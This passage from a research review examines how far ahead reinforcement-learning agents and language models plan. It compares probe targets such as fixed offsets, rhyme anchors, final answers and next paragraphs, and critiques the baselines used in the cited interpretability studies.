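The discount doesn't suggest a horizon of 16 steps in Mini PacMan either. If an agent earned the same reward at every step forever, the first 16 steps would contribute only 39% of its total discounted reward, so an agent with this discount would have good reason to look further ahead.

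The agents also had the same architecture, and in both cases training adjusted the memory using stretches of 20 steps at a time. That length is close to 16, but the Sokoban agent was trained in the same way, and its plans could still be read using a target with no such limit.

The Sokoban network's plan also shows little sign of fading with distance as a discounted reward would. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the activations storing its path do not appear to track discounted reward or path length. The network tends to choose shorter paths because it builds a path a few squares at a time, so a shorter one usually connects a box to its goal first.

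The next-occurrence target in Sokoban may also have reached about as far ahead, on average, as the 16-step window in Mini PacMan. The Sokoban episodes that Bush and colleagues used to train their probes averaged about 36 steps, so roughly 18 steps remained at an average moment, or somewhat more because long episodes contribute more moments. The same labelling rule can reach much further in Mini PacMan, where a single level can last hundreds of steps.

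This can't be the whole explanation, because Taufeeque and colleagues' probes could predict most box moves 50 steps ahead in harder Sokoban levels. But it shows that "until the end of the episode" can mean very different numbers of steps in different games. Researchers can measure the typical value of H from recorded episodes before they train any probe.

The horizon can be predicted from training when training sets one explicitly. *PonderPounce-WM* (2026) describes a robot controller with three separate groups of activations, which learn to predict what will happen 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds ahead. Linear probes that read only the matching group explained about 39%, 52% and 59% of the variation in the outcome. When a probe read a group trained for a different time, its predictions got worse as the gap between the two times grew. For a network like this, the natural target is a fixed offset taken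 from the designers' settings.

A training goal can also affect what a probe finds when the goal doesn't include the probed variable. *AdaPolicy* (2026) trains a robot to predict its next block of actions as well as the current one. Linear probes predicted an object's position 48 steps ahead with an average error of 9.4 pixels, compared with 17.6 pixels for a version without the extra goal and 16.1 pixels for a version that learned to predict features of the future directly. The Mini PacMan agent learned only from the game's rewards, so any limit on its planning must have come from which behavior the game rewarded.

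### Irreversible moves and moving ghosts

The two games differ in ways that could affect how far ahead planning is useful. The explanations below are conjectures that nobody has tested on these agents.

Many mistakes in Sokoban are permanent. Whether a push is safe can depend on a box the agent will move much later, so an agent that plans only a few steps ahead will often make a level unsolvable. In Mini PacMan, the agent can usually come back for food it left behind, so the order in which it visits distant squares matters much less. Being caught by a ghost is permanent, but the danger usually comes from nearby ghosts.

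The other difference is that nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it. A plan that was good ten steps ago is still good, and the network can keep extending it. In Mini PacMan, the ghosts move every turn, and a path that was safe may soon be blocked. This would fit Bush and colleagues' impression that the agent often changes large parts of its plan.

Agents that search explicitly provide some indirect support. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained MuZero agents on Mini PacMan and Sokoban with different search depths, then measured how well the agents played without any search. In Mini PacMan, deeper search during training went with lower rewards (a rank correlation of −0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1). In Sokoban it went with higher rewards (0.59), although a depth of two steps already gave reasonable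 results.

This evidence has three weaknesses. First, the errors in MuZero's learned model of the game add up over long searches. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents more search at test time, Mini PacMan rewards fell with the learned model but rose with an exact simulator. Looking far ahead may therefore be useful in Mini PacMan but hard to do accurately.

Second, the ghosts in their version move partly at random. Bush and colleagues' ghosts chase the agent with a shortest-path search, and the paper mentions no randomness. Such ghosts would be predictable in principle, but the network would have to work out how they would respond to each path it considers.

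Third, the MuZero agents used a discount of 0.97 in Mini PacMan and 0.99 in Sokoban. At 0.99, a reward 115 steps away has a weight of 0.31, about ten times its weight at 0.97. For these agents, unlike those of Bush and colleagues, the discount could explain part of the difference.

To distinguish the two conjectures, researchers could train the same DRC design on Mini PacMan without ghosts, and on a version of Sokoban in which the agent can pull boxes as well as push them. They could then probe each agent with the same set of windows, fixed in advance to avoid mistaking a chance match for a real effect. If moving ghosts keep plans short, the best window should be longer without ghosts. If irreversible moves make long plans worthwhile, the best window should be shorter when the agent can undo its pushes.

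## Language models: a set number of tokens ahead or a set place in the text

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. A researcher looking for planning in such a model has to choose a horizon, as with the Mini PacMan agent. The target can be the token a set number of places ahead, or the token at a place that the structure of the text defines, such as the last word of a line. (It can also describe a whole paragraph or answer.)

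### The token k places ahead

A fixed-offset probe reads the activations at position i and predicts the token at position i + k. At k = 1, this is the token the model is about to output, so only larger values of k test for foresight. Researchers train a separate probe for each layer and k, usually on every position in a collection of texts.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict tokens up to four places ahead from the activations of GPT-J-6B, a model with 28 layers. They used linear probes and a second method, which copied the activations into a separate run of the model on a short learned prompt and let the remaining layers finish the computation. For the token after the next, the second method's best accuracy was above 48%, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that guesses each token from the one before it. The linear probes were less accurate than the second method.

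Two choices make these figures look better than they would on ordinary text. Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. The stronger reader also received the tokens in between, so after "Madison Square Garden is located in" it was given "New" before it had to predict "York". This reader predicted the token after next correctly 95% of the time when GPT-J was at least 90% confident about the next token, but only 26% of the time when GPT-J was less than 30% confident. This suggests that much of what it recovered may have been the rest of a familiar phrase.

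In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine asked whether models prepare information for later tokens. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that they found little signal in small models and modest predictability in larger ones. Since then, researchers have moved from ordinary text to tasks, mainly rhyming couplets, in which later text constrains what comes before it.

### Ordinary text

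In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested both kinds of target on the same models. They began with a control to check that probes can't predict distant tokens in arbitrary text. They had each model continue 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and trained linear probes on 1,000 of the continuations. The three main models were Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. A prediction counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five.

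Accuracy fell steadily as k grew. At k = 8, in every layer of all three models, the probes' confidence intervals overlapped a baseline that ignores the passage and predicts the most frequent tokens.

This null result comes from a very large probe trained on limited data. Qwen3-32B has 5,120 activations per position and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a linear probe for it has about 778 million weights. The training set had roughly 100,000 positions, judging by the size of the test set. More data might have raised the last usable k somewhat. But probes of the same size succeeded on couplets with only 1,000 training examples, so probe size can't be the whole explanation.

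### The word that ends the line

The idea of looking for a plan at the end of a line comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and ideally each stands for one concept. The researchers then traced which features led to a given output, so they did not have to choose an offset beforehand.

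*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token between the two lines. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line to fit the new ending.

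Jacopin (2026) adds in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the edits worked only at the newline. When the Anthropic researchers injected a new word there in 25 poems, the model's next line contained it 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Ma and Rui turned this into a target for a linear probe. They generated 1,200 couplets with another model, removed the second line, and let each model under study write its own. The label was the last word of that new line. They trained separate probes on the activations at the last word of the first line, at the newline, and at each of the first few tokens of the second line.

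The rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the newline. The probes on ordinary text had failed at that distance, but the probes at the newline did far better. They also did much better than probes at the start of the second line, even though those were closer to the rhyme word. With a fixed offset in ordinary text, by contrast, accuracy falls with distance.

Ma and Rui measured the gap in accuracy between the newline and the first token of the second line, taking the largest gap across layers. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8B, the confidence interval for the gap included zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear gap.

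However, a high score at the newline may not reflect a plan. The first line's last word determines the rhyme, and attention can carry information about that word to the newline. A probe could learn which words are usually rhymed with "fright" and predict "night" even if the model had not chosen a word. Ma and Rui raise a similar objection. A baseline probe that received only the first line's last word would show how much of the score comes from that word alone.

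### Why one anchor covers many offsets

The end of a line is an anchor, a position defined by structure. Its distance from the newline varies from line to line. The table shows four second lines from these studies and counts words instead of tokens for simplicity.

| Second line | 6th word | 7th word | 8th word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His hunger was like a starving rabbit | starving | rabbit | (next line) | rabbit |
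| His hunger was a powerful habit | habit | (next line) | (next line) | habit |
| And hoped that dawn would end the night | end | the | night | night |
| And hoped that someone would appear | appear | (next line) | (next line) | appear |

Suppose a network stores the rhyme word at the newline but not how many words away it is. The stored word is the correct label in every row of the last column, but in only two rows of the column for the sixth word and one row of each of the next two columns.

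Suppose a probe at the newline perfectly reads the model's stored last word for the line. If the probe's target is the token k tokens ahead, it is right on the lines whose last word comes k tokens after the newline. If the last word is equally likely to be 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 tokens away, the probe scores 20% at each of those offsets. A researcher would see five weak results, but the same probe would score 100% if its target were the line's last word.

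Ordinary text dilutes the signal further, because the probe trains on every position and most positions don't precede a planned word. Suppose the model had planned the word at one position in 20, from a distance equally likely to be any of ten values. A probe for one value of k could then gain on at most 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of positions. Ma and Rui's confidence intervals for ordinary text are about ±0.5 percentage points, so a gain this small could easily go undetected. Their null result at k = 8 shows that distant tokens are not generally readable, but it doesn't rule out occasional plans.

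The anchored target is the last word before the next line break, however far away that break is. This makes it a next-occurrence target, like the arrows on Sokoban squares, which also don't specify timing.

An anchored target is also a fixed-offset target when the structure of the text fixes the distance to the anchor. Hanna and Ameisen tested such a case with sentences like their accountant example, where the article comes next and the noun starts one token later, so the anchored target is at k = 2. Of the Qwen3 models they studied, from 0.6B to 14B, only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the smallest always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models often failed, but strengthening their features for the planned noun fivefold made "an" much more likely where it was correct, so these models represented the noun even though their output gave little sign of it.

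### Which position the model uses

Ma and Rui used activation patching, the method that Jenner and colleagues had applied to chess, to test whether models use the rhyme information at the newline. They ran a model on two first lines that ended in words with different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied the activations at one position from the second run into the first and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". They used five such pairs, with 20 samples for each. The table gives the success rate for patching one position at all layers.

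| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models in which patching the newline had a substantial effect. In the other 13, patching succeeded at most 7% of the time. Probes with the anchored target had correctly found rhyme information at the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but these models barely used it at that position.

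In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui also patched one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the newline did not. Around layer 30 the pattern reversed, and patching the newline at layer 33 succeeded 63% of the time (confidence interval 48% to 78%).

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui replaced only what these heads passed on from the last word, the rhyme changed 57% of the time. Patching single heads or randomly chosen sets of heads had no measurable effect.

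The success of patching the last word is weak evidence of planning. In four of the five successful examples they show, Ma and Rui patched one of the first three layers, where the activations hold little more than the word itself. Patching there is almost the same as changing the prompt. A model that only looks back at the previous line when it needs a rhyme would respond the same way.

### Whether the rest of the line fits the plan

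To separate planning from looking back, researchers test whether an intervention that changes the rhyme also changes the words before it. Maar and colleagues did this for 23 open models with 1B to 32B parameters. They took the average activations for lines with one rhyme, such as "-ight", subtracted the average for lines with another, such as "-ing", and added the difference at one position while the model wrote the second line.

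Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. Adding it at the newline had a large effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui's finding for Gemma3 27B. A 9B model used the newline and Llama-3.1-70B did not, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses it.

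Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to complete what was left. If the model had built the second line towards its rhyme, it should pick a word with that rhyme more often than chance, even without seeing the first line. All 23 models did, and they did almost as well with rhymes that the researchers had imposed. The researchers conclude that models as small as 1 billion parameters plan.

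Subject matter, rather than a plan, could also explain the result. Words ending in "-ight" include "night" and "light", so the average activations for lines with this rhyme may also carry the lines' subject matter. Adding the vector could make the model write about darkness, which would make "night" an easy word to end on.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about couplets. When they edited the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen3 models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under the edit, and had the model finish each with the edit still active. The new rhyme was equally likely in both cases, so the altered line had not made it more likely.

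In Maar and colleagues' test, the model has access only to the second line. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, it can also attend to the edited first line, which may supply the rhyme regardless of what the second line contains, so a modest contribution from the second line would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that the second line and its ending fit together, but it doesn't show how they come to fit.

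Hanna and Ameisen traced features in the larger Qwen3 models and found that these models mostly handle the rhyme near the end of the second line. There, features that mark the approaching line end make the model retrieve the first line's sound. In a few couplets, features promoted one specific word shortly before the model wrote it, such as "night" before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while a model continued ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote whole phrases leading up to the word. Any plan of this kind covers a few tokens instead of a line.

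Jacopin's results on two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, also point to a late decision. Jacopin gave Gemma a poem that lacked only its final word and injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 for every position except the last token, where it rose to 0.457. In later experiments, the same edit at the newline had no effect in either model. Because Gemma had only the final word left to write, the first experiment is evidence about how the model picks a rhyme, not about how it plans a line.

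In Jacopin's tests, six methods other than transcoder features, including two kinds of probe, failed to change Gemma's rhymes. Jacopin first concluded that only transcoder features could reveal such decisions, but later limited the claim to the methods tested, citing Maar and colleagues' success with simple averages.

### Criteria that do not fix the offset

Because the probe's designer chooses k in all these fixed-offset studies, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* proposes criteria that work at any distance. It uses sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, break activations down into features. A model counts as planning for a later token if some feature active at an earlier position meets both of these conditions:

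- **Future-token encoding:** the feature promotes that token. The later token must be among the top tokens when the feature's vector goes directly through the model's output stage.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature's vector changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later one, and the later token disappears from the output.

The paper calls it improvisation when a feature encodes the later token but matters only immediately before the model writes that token. It labels a case "can't say" if the later token already appears in the prompt or if the edit makes the model produce nonsense.

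Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a 100-token prompt gives about 42 million combinations of layer, feature and position to search. To narrow the search, the method first finds the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that best explain the next token, then keeps only those that promote a later token in the output. It tests these in groups that point to the same later token, then looks for the earliest position where the edit still works.

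Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria at any token of the line. Features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model appears to have improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude had planned its own.

They then took 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and the rest received neither label. The planning cases show how much the offset can vary within one model:

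- In a sorting problem, a feature at the word "sorted" already promoted the "1" that the model wrote 11 tokens later to sort by the second element. Without it, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed.
- In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, a feature in the prompt promoted the "2" of a formula that began more than 160 tokens later. Without it, the model wrote a different and incorrect program.

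No single k would have found both cases. Results from the base model, before instruction tuning, also suggest that the labels capture a real difference between planning and improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one failure it seemed to pursue two plans at once, and suppressing the wrong one led it to the correct formula.

The second criterion is weaker than it looks because an edit that changes the next token usually changes the rest of the program too, and a short token such as "1" may disappear for that reason alone. Only the first criterion links the feature to a particular later token, and it requires only that this token be among the ten the feature promotes most. The paper reports features that met both criteria although most of the tokens they promoted seemed unrelated to the task.

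The method also replaces one choice with several, including how many promoted tokens to consider and how strongly to edit. Most importantly, the researcher needs the finished text to know which later tokens the model wrote. The method therefore explains an output after the fact, whereas a trained probe can be applied before the model has written the rest.

### Mutual information between compressed activations

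A second alternative does without labels. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's activations before it starts writing have in common with its activations at each later token. They argue that a probe's score mixes what the activations contain with what the probe can learn. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect two sets of activations for each example. The first covers every position in the prompt and every layer except the last. The second is the last layer at one later token, which determines the token that the model writes next.
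2. Train a small network for each set to compress the activations into a single code from a short list and then rebuild them from that code. In the main test, the list had 256 codes for the prompt and 64 for the later token.
3. Run both compressors over the whole dataset and count how often each pair of codes occurs together.
4. Compute the mutual information from these counts.
5. Repeat for each later token and divide by the highest value, so that the results show how the shared information changes with distance.

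For codes a and b, the mutual information is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

where the sum covers all pairs of codes. It measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. With two equally common codes on each side, it is 1 bit if the codes always match, about 0.28 bits if they match 80% of the time, and zero if they match half the time.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sequences from an invented grammar, and the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value ten tokens later. In the second, the prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered points, and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. The shared information stayed high for later steps. On short paths, the prompt's activations shared more information with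 the second intermediate point than with the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal.

They also tested whether the model represents answers it doesn't give. Each path problem had two correct paths and a decoy that started at point 1 but led elsewhere. In models with ordinary next-token training, the prompt's activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model didn't give as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45.

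For comparison, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained two-layer probes on the grammar task, one for each offset. Probes that predicted the later token were clearly better than chance only for the next token. Probes that predicted the later activations had nearly the same error at every offset. They call these results inconclusive. Mutual information gave a smoothly falling curve on the same task.

This comparison is weaker evidence about probes than it seems. The mutual information also fell quickly on the grammar task, which partly matches the results from the first type of probe. The probes were not tested on the path task, where the longer horizon appeared, and they might have succeeded there.

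Ustaomeroglu and colleagues illustrate their objection to probes with a target that is always zero. A probe predicts this target perfectly, although the activations share no information with it. This is a good reason not to compare raw scores between targets, but comparing the probe with a baseline that always predicts zero would also reveal the problem.

The method still requires the researcher to choose an offset, because each measurement compares the prompt with the token a fixed number of places later. This does no harm in the path task, where all paths in a dataset have the same length, so each offset always refers to the same step and works as a set place in the text. In the grammar task, sequences range from 16 to 67 tokens and the prompt can end anywhere from the 8th to the 24th, so a given offset does not refer to a consistent place in the structure. Part of the fast decline in that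 task could come from this mismatch instead of a short planning horizon.

The compression also limits what the measure can detect. The compressors learn to rebuild the activations as a whole, so a plan that takes up only a small part of them might be missing from the code. The typical error in rebuilding the prompt's activations was large, at 47% of their size on the grammar task and 75% on the short paths. On artificial data with known mutual information, the method ranked the cases correctly but did not recover the exact values, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rely only on comparisons within one experiment.

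Finally, the activations in the path task would share some information with later tokens even if the model did not plan and worked out each step only when it reached it, because the prompt determines which answers are correct and the activations encode the prompt. The comparison with the decoy path reduces this worry, because the decoy is also in the prompt. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they state that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning.

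## Language models: the next word, the paragraph or the whole answer

In the rhyme studies, the target was a single word, however far ahead it came, but a language-model probe can also target larger units. From the same activations, researchers can try to predict the exact token the model will write five places later, the content of its next paragraph, or a property of its whole answer, such as its length or the option it finally chooses. Larger units are usually easier to predict, but often because the label can be predicted from the prompt alone.

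### Coarse and fine targets

Suppose a prompt asks a model to write to Maria about Saturday's picnic, now that rain is forecast. The table shows four invented replies and their labels under three targets.

| Reply | Fifth word | Decision | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| We should move the picnic to Sunday. | picnic | postpone | the picnic |
| Because of the rain, let's meet on Sunday. | let's | postpone | the picnic |
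| How about the day after, when it's dry? | after | postpone | the picnic |
| Let's keep Saturday but eat in my kitchen. | eat | move indoors | the picnic |

If the model decides to postpone before it writes anything, but has not yet chosen the wording, only the decision target matches its plan. The fifth word depends on the phrasing, and the prompt already gives the subject, whatever the model decides.

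Now suppose a researcher collects many prompts about rained-off events. The model postpones half of the events and moves the other half indoors, and simple features of the prompt don't reveal which. Each decision has three equally likely wordings, and all six wordings have different fifth words. A probe that reads the decision perfectly then has these scores:

| Target | Best guess without activations | Perfect reading of the decision |
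|---|---|---|
| Fifth word | 17% | 33% |
| Decision | 50% | 100% |
| Subject | 100% | 100% |

With 100 wordings per decision instead of three, accuracy on the fifth word would rise only from 0.5% to 1%, which is easy to miss in a small test set. The information gained is still one bit, the same as for the decision itself. Measuring the gain in bits would help in principle, but the probe would need far more data to achieve that gain.

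Before the model generates its first word, its activations depend only on the prompt, so a baseline can only show that a simple predictor can't recover the label from the prompt.

### Three targets for a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tried to predict three things from the activations h at each token of such reasoning: the next eight tokens, the length of the reasoning and the final answer. For the next tokens, the probe computes

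h′ = GeLU((h + e_k) A) B

The vector e_k specifies which of the eight tokens the probe should predict. The matrix A compresses the result to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple non-linear function, and B expands the numbers again. The model's own output stage then turns h′ into a probability for every token. The final-answer probe drops e_k, and the length probe replaces the output stage with a layer that outputs one number.

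The 12 tasks ranged from commonsense questions to problems that need many exact steps. In Parity, the model decides whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Cycle, it decides whether a path joins two points in a network. Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and a 7B model they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The 7B model's reasoning was more regular and shorter, averaging about 1,300 characters against 10,600 for Qwen3-32B, so they treated the 7B model as an upper bound on planning.

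| Target | Parity | Cycle | Commonsense and knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next eight tokens | Readable further ahead | Readable further ahead | Accuracy falls quickly |
| Length of the reasoning | Predictable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Final answer | Chance until the last digit | Chance until the path or cycle is complete | Partly readable from the start |

Even in the 7B model, the probe's top five predictions included the true token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Accuracy was much lower in Qwen3-32B.

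On Parity, the final-answer probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted all digits but one, and 0.97 after the last digit. For Qwen3-32B, the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.94. Reasoning length was predictable on Parity because the model goes through the digits one by one, so longer sequences take longer reasoning. On Cycle, reasoning length depends on the path between the two points, which can't be predicted from the size of the graph.

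On commonsense and knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the final answer from the first few tokens. These early predictions were correct less often than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when it had to reply without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues call them a "gist" that comes from pattern matching. Still, when they let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens, average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. The model skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the questions in one commonsense test and on none in Parity.

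Xu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "myopic" planning horizon, in which activations mainly support the next local step.

### How far this conclusion depends on the unit

The results for upcoming tokens agree with those of Ma and Rui, whose fixed-offset probes on ordinary text fell to their baseline at eight tokens. But a model can phrase the same reasoning step in many ways, so token accuracy would fall just as quickly if the model had planned the step but not its wording. The longer horizon on Parity and Cycle is equally ambiguous, because the reasoning there follows a fixed pattern that a probe can learn to continue.

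The Parity answer is a poor test of planning, though a demanding test of knowledge. Suppose a model has a complete plan before it starts: go through the digits in order, keep a running count and report whether the count is even or odd. It still can't know the answer until it has processed the last digit, so the final-answer probe would stay at chance until then, as Xu and colleagues found. A target that matches the procedure might be whether the model will count a second time, as Qwen3-32B does in one of their examples.

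The length target also assumes that a plan fixes the number of tokens, but the Sokoban results showed that a network can store a route without storing its timing.

The results are good evidence that these models don't represent the outcome of a long calculation in advance, and that single activations contain little information about the exact wording beyond the next few tokens. They don't rule out plans for the next few reasoning steps, because none of the three targets is defined at that scale.

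### The final answer or the next candidate

A final-answer probe can also succeed by detecting the next word rather than the final answer. Just before a model writes "Anna", its activations must contain what it needs to write "Anna", whether or not Anna is its final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated these two possibilities by training the same kind of probe on two targets at the same position.

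One experiment used puzzles with several named candidates and kept only the cases that the model solved. The probe read the activations at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, provided the model had not yet named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the final answer only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). The results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B, at 86.7% and 24.0%.

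The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, 85.7% one token before, and 38.9% two tokens after. To check whether the probe was too weak, Han and colleagues added an artificial final-answer signal to the activations. The probe detected this signal at a tenth of its full strength, though a natural signal might take another form.

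Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern when they ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, and used a probe that combined the activations of all the reasoning so far. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, and an attempt at a matched comparison failed because the probe for the next candidate did not train reliably. They conclude that what a probe can decode depends on the target and on the experimental procedure.

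One likely factor is how much of the text the probe reads. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on a single token were near chance at every layer, but an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and pools the activations, worked well.

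On MMLU, the attention probe was accurate from the beginning of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it started near chance and improved gradually. When Boppana and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the results followed the same pattern. This shows that the model could already answer the MMLU questions early on, so the probe was not just computing the answers itself. It does not show that the model had planned the reasoning it went on to write.

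In versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the answer was generally easier to decode early on in larger models. The short horizon that Xu and colleagues measured in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters may therefore not hold for much larger ones.

### Properties of the whole answer

Xu and colleagues probed during the reasoning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict six properties of the whole answer from the activations that the model uses to produce the answer's first token.

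| Property | Task | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow an instruction | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a math problem step by step | Number of steps |
| Character choice | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Which of five options |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Whether the choice is correct |
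| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then agree or disagree | Whether the verdict is true |

They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base models they were built from. The probes had one hidden layer, and using more than 128 hidden values rarely improved them. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the true ones in the chat models and more weakly, but still positively, in the base models. For the other four properties, the probes beat chance, which was 25% for the animals, 20% for the multiple-choice options and 50% for the last two. The probes also beat chance on a dataset they had not been trained on, though they were less accurate there.

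The probes predicted the length of an answer much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Probe accuracy for the animal and for answer confidence was high at the start of the answer, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models first outline the answer, then work on local wording, and finally have enough context to make the outcome clear.

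The main weakness is that chance is a low baseline for such coarse targets. A long math problem usually needs more steps, and a probe could learn this without detecting any plan, much as the length of the digit sequence predicted the length of the reasoning on Parity. Testing on a second dataset doesn't remove the problem, because long problems need more steps there too. "Answer confidence" is a label for whether the model gets the question right, so a probe that detects the question's difficulty would do well. The baseline should have been a classifier given only the prompt text.

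Dong and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this for reasoning length in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. Linear probes on the activations for the question predicted how many reasoning tokens the model would write, and changing the strength of a particular direction in the activations changed that number. This is much better evidence that the model uses the information than a correlation would be. However, the direction may work by making the marker that ends the reasoning more or less likely, in which case it controls how readily the model stops rather than planning the steps.

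Xu and colleagues found length hard to predict on most tasks, but the two results may be compatible, because a model could have a rough setting for how much to reason without having a precise count.

### Reading out the next paragraph

A paragraph lies between a token and a whole answer, but it has no short list of possible labels. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, therefore decoded the activations into text and compared it with the paragraph the model went on to write. They had Llama-3.2-3B write texts from prompts that gave a title and a list of topics, and they read the activations at the blank line between paragraphs. They used two methods:

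- **Continuation.** They gave a fresh copy of the model a prompt containing only a blank line, replaced the activations there with the saved ones, and let the model write up to 128 tokens. This requires no training.
- **Text autoencoder.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses a text into a list of numbers and can turn the list back into text. They trained a linear map from the saved activations to the autoencoder's 1,024 numbers for the next paragraph, and then decoded the result.

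They scored the output by cosine similarity, which compares the two texts as vectors and gives 1 when the vectors point the same way. A language model also graded how well the subject and the details matched. For comparison, they gave a model only the first few tokens of the true paragraph and had it write the rest. As an upper reference, they had the original model write the paragraph again with its full context.

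| Measure | Continuation | Text autoencoder | First tokens revealed | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 (5 tokens) | 0.82 |
| Related subject or closer | 43% | 76% | 51% (10 tokens) | 99% |
| Shared details with supporting facts | 15% | 3% | 17% (5 tokens) | 79% |

A model given only the blank line had a similarity score of 0.20 and produced a related subject in 4% of cases. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations contain about as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens do. This comparison measures how much information can be read from the activations, but not how far ahead the model plans.

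The autoencoder method did best on the subject but worst on the details. In one example, the model wrote about identifying migraine triggers. The autoencoder method produced a vague paragraph about managing migraines, and the continuation method produced one about sleep.

The subject score is weak evidence of planning. The prompt lists the topics, and neighbouring paragraphs tend to share a subject, so a method that read only the previous paragraph might also score well. Pochinkov and colleagues did not include such a baseline. On the details, which are harder to guess, neither method did better than five revealed tokens.

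They also tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the activations at the end of the prompt. The decoded outline's subject was at least moderately similar to the true outline's in 54% of cases, but the two outlines shared even minimal details in only 24%. They suggest that a model of this size either doesn't plan whole texts or stores such plans in a form that a linear map can't read.

To find out when information about the next paragraph appears, they applied the continuation method to single tokens around the blank line, this time in Gemma-2-9B. The model wrote two paragraphs on unrelated topics. The decoded text's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. They take this as moderate evidence that the model plans a paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph.

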